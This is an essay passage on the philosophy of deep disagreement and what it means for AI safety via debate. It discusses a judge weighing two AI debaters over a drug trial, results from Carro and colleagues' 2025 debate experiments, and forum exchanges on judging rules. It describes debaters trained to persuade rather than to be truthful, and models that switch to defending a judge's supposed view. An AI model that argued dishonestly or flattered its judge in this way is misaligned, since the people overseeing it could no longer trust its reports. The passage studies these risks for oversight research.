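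Feldman defines a disagreement as rationally resolvable if there is some way of presenting arguments and evidence that would make it rational to stop disagreeing, whether or not the people involved would respond rationally. He then argues that disagreements about framework propositions are also resolvable in this sense. For example, a person's evidence, taken broadly, supports the claim that groups have moral standing, counts against it, or does neither. If it does neither, both sides should suspend judgment.

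Settling the choice of standard by debate seems to assume that there is a fact about what the evidence supports, which a permissivist would deny. Feldman answers that people can also discuss which evidence supports which conclusions, and should suspend judgment if they find no reason to prefer one view. If several responses are acceptable, he doesn't see what either side could still reject in the other's response.

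Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, argues that a resolution should involve more than consensus. She also distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. On the first, which Feldman addresses, framework propositions are by nature immune to argument. On the second, which scholars of argumentation have tended to adopt, the parties lack common ground to argue from. Feldman's reply seems less effective against the second reading, because two people with little common ground may not agree that their evidence is balanced.

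Philosophers also dispute whether people in a deep disagreement should become less confident. On the equal weight view, a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own, and *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* argues that this makes deep disagreements between peers rationally resolvable. Klemens Kappel describes an opposing intuition that if I can explain why someone with your outlook would reach a false conclusion, your disagreement is what I expected and gives me no reason to become less confident. In terms of probability, your dissent has a likelihood ratio of 1 if I would have expected it equally whether I was right or wrong.

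Suspending judgment is less useful to someone who has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgment, but the patient goes without surgery while she waits. Likewise, a regulator who suspends judgment about a drug has not approved it.

Suspending judgment about the weight of a trial also doesn't tell the judge what probability to adopt. In case B, averaging the experts' probabilities gives 65%, while averaging their likelihood ratios gives 2.5, or about 71%. If the judge approves drugs above 70%, the verdict depends on which average the judge uses. The judge can avoid this by declaring a draw, but a draw rewards both debaters equally, so the debate provides no training signal.

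### Arguing from what the parties share

The other main reply to Fogelin is that people who disagree about one standard usually agree on many others. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, saw "no cause for alarm". According to Feldman, Lugg pointed out that people can reason about a claim such as "groups have moral standing" by working out its consequences, comparing it with similar claims and considering objections. Other critics think arguers need shared skills and rules of procedure more than shared beliefs.

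This reply works well for standards that rest on other standards. For example, the sceptic's rule about dropouts is a rule of thumb that both experts could test against past trials, using statistics they both accept. The reply works less well for basic standards, such as trusting memory or perception, because there may be nothing further to test them against.

The philosopher Michael Lynch discusses this problem in *In Praise of Reason*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem starts when someone asks for a defence of a method of forming beliefs. The defence must use some method, which needs its own defence. The chain of defences can go on forever, stop at an undefended method, or return to the method it started with. None of these seems to justify the original method.

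The last possibility is called epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends a source of belief with premises that come from that source. William Alston, who introduced the term in this sense, argued that only such arguments can show that our basic sources, such as perception and memory, are reliable. He thought these arguments could still justify their conclusions. In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva argue that he was right to be uneasy about them and that their uses are more limited than he thought.

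One limit of debate is that a debater may gain little by using a method to defend itself. Suppose a debater defends an oracle by asking it whether it is reliable, and it answers yes. An unreliable oracle would probably have given the same answer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a judge who distrusts the oracle has little reason to change their mind. A circular test is stronger evidence if the method could have failed it. For example, eyesight could have contradicted itself whenever people looked twice, and the fact that it usually doesn't is some evidence that it is reliable.

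Lynch's own solution is to appeal to practical reasons. A society has to decide which methods to teach in schools and which research to fund, and he argues that there are moral and prudential reasons to favour some methods even if nobody can prove that they lead to the truth. A judge could accept this and adopt a common standard for trials because it is open and easy to check, but those qualities would not be a reason to think the drug works.

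### The novice and the two experts

A judge who cannot evaluate a standard directly might instead ask which expert to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if only experts can assess it and exoteric if the novice can assess it too. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. For example, only an astronomer can assess a prediction of an eclipse beforehand, but anyone can check it on the predicted day by looking at the sky.

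Goldman considers five sources of evidence that the novice could use. Each becomes less useful when the experts are AI systems trained to persuade, and the novice cannot use most of these sources to distinguish between two copies of one system.

The first is the experts' arguments. The novice can check the parts that don't require expertise, and this works equally well with AI debaters. The novice may not understand the rest, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other evades them. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is a practised speaker. Training debaters to persuade makes that problem worse. If the debaters are two copies of the same model, neither can perform better because it knows more. One must do better by chance or because its position is easier to defend, which favours the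 truth only if true positions are easier to defend.

The second source is how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman points out that extra supporters add nothing if they would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true. Suppose each of three independent experts is right 80% of the time. Each one's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if all three agree, the combined ratio is 64. If the three were instead copies that always gave the same answer, the combined ratio would be 4. Different AI systems fall between these two cases because they share some errors.

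The third source is other people's appraisals of the experts, including their qualifications. Test results and audits could play this role for AI systems, and might show that one system answers medical questions more accurately than another. But they can't help a judge choose between two copies of the same system, because both copies have the same results. A test of knowledge also reveals little about whether a system will argue honestly when it is rewarded for winning.

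Fourth, the novice can look for interests and biases. If one doctor owns shares in the drug company and the other does not, the novice has a reason to trust the second more. In a debate, both sides have the same interest in winning, so that interest gives the novice no reason to trust one over the other. If the debaters are two copies of the same model, comparing them also won't reveal any other bias they share.

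Goldman thinks the fifth source, the experts' track records, may be the best. Even a novice can count how many of an expert's past predictions came true. Two copies of the same model share one track record, so the judge can't use it to choose between them, but the judge could keep a record of past debates instead. If the winning side turned out to be right in 45 of 50 earlier debates about clinical trials, that would be a reason to trust the next verdict. Such a record would reflect the judge's reliability as well as the debaters'. The debates would have to be recent, because further training could change how the debaters win, and they would have to be about similar questions whose correct answers later became known.

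Goldman's approach therefore gives a judge little basis for trusting one copy's expertise over the other's. The judge has to rely on the arguments, or on records of how well each standard has worked.

### Case B as a debate

Suppose two AI debaters argue the positions of the proponent and the sceptic, beginning with the design of the disputed trial. In this invented version, 2,000 patients received the drug and 2,000 received a placebo. In the drug group 500 patients dropped out, as did 200 in the placebo group, and nobody knows whether they recovered.

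| Assumption about the missing patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 720 of 1,800 (40%) |
| None recovered | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 720 of 2,000 (36%) |
| None recovered with the drug, all recovered with the placebo | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 920 of 2,000 (46%) |

The proponent can point out that the drug's advantage disappears only under an extreme assumption like the last one. The sceptic might answer that patients on the placebo left because they felt better, while those on the drug left because they felt worse. The dispute is then about evidence again, because the sceptic's low ratio depends on a factual claim that researchers could check by contacting some of the missing patients. If the sceptic instead discounted all trials with many dropouts on principle, the dispute would remain.

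The debaters could also argue about how similar trials have fared. Suppose 40 older drugs each had an early trial with many dropouts, and researchers have since established which of the drugs worked. The early trial had a good result for 16 of the 20 drugs that worked and 8 of the 20 that did not. This gives a ratio of 2, which is double one expert's ratio and half the other's.

Each debater can then argue for a narrower comparison. The proponent picks trials in which patients left because of side effects, where 9 of 10 working drugs and 3 of 10 useless ones had good results, for a ratio of 3. The sceptic picks trials in which the drug group lost more patients than the placebo group, where the figures are 9 of 10 and 6 of 10, for a ratio of 1.5. The disputed trial has both features, but too few past trials have both to settle the matter.

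Looking at past trials has turned much of the dispute into one about evidence and narrowed the range of reasonable answers from 50% to 80% down to 60% to 75%. A smaller disagreement about standards remains, over which past trials are similar enough to count. A judge who only has to say whether the drug is more likely than not to work can now do so, because the whole range is above 50%.

A third approach is to appeal to the judge's past verdicts. The proponent might show that last year the judge accepted an unfavourable trial of another drug despite equally heavy dropouts. If the judge can find no relevant difference between the trials, they have made a mistake, but they could correct it either by trusting the new trial more or by trusting the old one less. The appeal therefore exposes an error in reasoning without settling which standard to use. It is also easy to abuse, since a debater can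 search a long list of past verdicts for one that helps their case.

Finally, the debaters might argue about the threshold for approval. If approving a useless drug does four times as much harm as approving a working one does good, the judge should approve only drugs that have at least an 80% chance of working. Evidence about side effects and costs helps the judge estimate the harm a useless drug does. But how to weigh that harm against the benefits of a working drug is partly a question of values, which more evidence about the drug will not settle.

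When the debaters have no more of these moves to make, the verdict may still be right, but it reflects the judge's own standard more than anything the debate has shown.

### Debates on questions without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They started with 250 moral or causal scenarios and 50 questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four language models each of these 300 questions five times, treated each model's most common answer as its belief, and discarded any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145.

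The four models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. There was no answer key, so the researchers could not calculate how often the judge was right. They measured which side the models chose to defend, how often each side won, how consistent the judge was, and how another model rated the arguments.

Before some debates, researchers described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with it. The models then often chose to defend the judge's supposed view instead of their own, which they rarely did without this description. This is a problem for disputes about standards, because debaters who are free to choose their positions may both adopt the judge's standard and leave it unchallenged. Assigning positions at least ensures that one debater argues for the alternative.

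Models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. The researchers did not measure its beliefs beforehand, but it tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing. In the table below, "agreement" is the share of verdicts on a question that went to the side the judge picked more often. The last column shows the average agreement expected if the judge had tossed a coin each time.

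| Format | Verdicts per question | Agreement | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The judge was far more consistent than chance would predict, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. One side of a question may also have had better arguments. Without an answer key, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

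Two other results suggest that winning depended on more than the merits of a position. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models. Although models were more persuasive when defending their beliefs, GPT-5-chat rated their arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewarded the better-written argument would therefore often have sided with a debater arguing against its own beliefs.

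### Concepts the judge lacks

A judge may also lack the concepts needed to apply the right standard. An online discussion of debate's limits gave the example of a time traveller who tells someone in 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite that morning. It seemed that the listener would have to understand electricity, computers and the internet before believing him, while an opponent would only have to cast doubt on one of them.

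A researcher replied that the judge does not have to understand all this, only to find each disputed claim more plausible than its denial. The debate follows a single line of dispute instead of covering every concept, so in principle any judge above some minimum level of ability could follow it. The original critic accepted most of this, but nobody in the discussion showed what that minimum is or that people are above it.

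They disagreed for longer about a case in which accepted physics is wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue within the theory the judge already believes, while the honest one has to introduce a new theory. The reply was that the honest debater can start by pointing out where the old theory fails and explain the new one later. For example, astronomers could see that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's predictions before Einstein developed general relativity.

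This lets the judge start from their existing standard and end up replacing it, much as Lugg and Feldman suggest. It works only if there is a failure the judge can already recognise and enough time to get from that failure to the new theory. A judge who stops early will probably side with the familiar view, and training will then reward the debater who defended it.

### Rewarding arguments or reporting beliefs

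Another forum discussion was about what the judge should reward. The critic who opened it argued that the simplest rule, choosing the side that seems more likely to be right, trains debaters badly. Early in training, both sides' answers may be wrong, so catching one debater in an error is weak evidence that the other is right. Late in training, a judge who has learned to trust the debater who answers first may believe that debater whatever the opponent says.

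Competitive human debates often use a different rule, under which a claim stands unless the other side refutes it. The critic thought this would reward whoever spoke last. That is a realistic concern, because the debater who spoke second had an advantage in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Under a third rule, the first debater to say something visibly false loses. But then a debater who claims that a long list of numbers adds up to 92 has no reason to give subtotals, since each one is another chance to be caught.

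A researcher working on debate proposed that judges assume any unchallenged claim could survive a challenge in a slightly shorter debate. This assumption is false for untrained debaters and should become more accurate as debaters improve. He said that what a judge can infer from the assumption is an open research question.

In case B, if judges report their own beliefs, a sceptical judge will usually side with the sceptic however well the proponent argues. If the rule is instead to reward unanswered arguments, the proponent can win by raising a problem with the judge's standard that the sceptic cannot answer. This gives debaters more reason to challenge the standard, but also more to gain from tricks that leave an opponent without a reply.

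### Philosophical questions

Some researchers doubt that debate can reliably settle philosophical questions. In a discussion connected with the UK AI Security Institute's proposal for avoiding human errors, one participant argued that people easily accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Philosophers in different traditions remain confident in incompatible views. He thought people might still make progress if left to themselves, but that the process was too fragile to survive AI systems that search for persuasive arguments.

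Another participant compared philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is false but works well within limits. Even if debate failed to reveal the better theory, it might still show that a question falls outside the range where the current one has worked. The system would then decline to answer, which would limit what developers could do with it. That is acceptable unless they are competing with someone who needs no such limit. The first participant objected that nobody can state precisely where our philosophical theories are reliable.

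A third participant separated questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer, where people have to work out what they want. He put ethics and much of decision theory in the second group, and thought that deciding how to deliberate about them was a separate problem from making debate work. Many philosophers would reject that view of ethics, but the distinction is useful for case B. Whether the drug works has a true answer, but there may be no true answer to how many useless drugs a society should accept to get one good drug sooner.

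If a question has no true answer, an honest debater has no false answer to expose, so the conjecture that lies are harder to defend does not apply. A debate could still correct factual mistakes and show people consequences they had overlooked. Researchers could check whether people keep the opinion they formed in a debate after hearing the arguments in a different order or from different debaters. A stable opinion would be less likely to depend on presentation, but it could still come from a shared bias.
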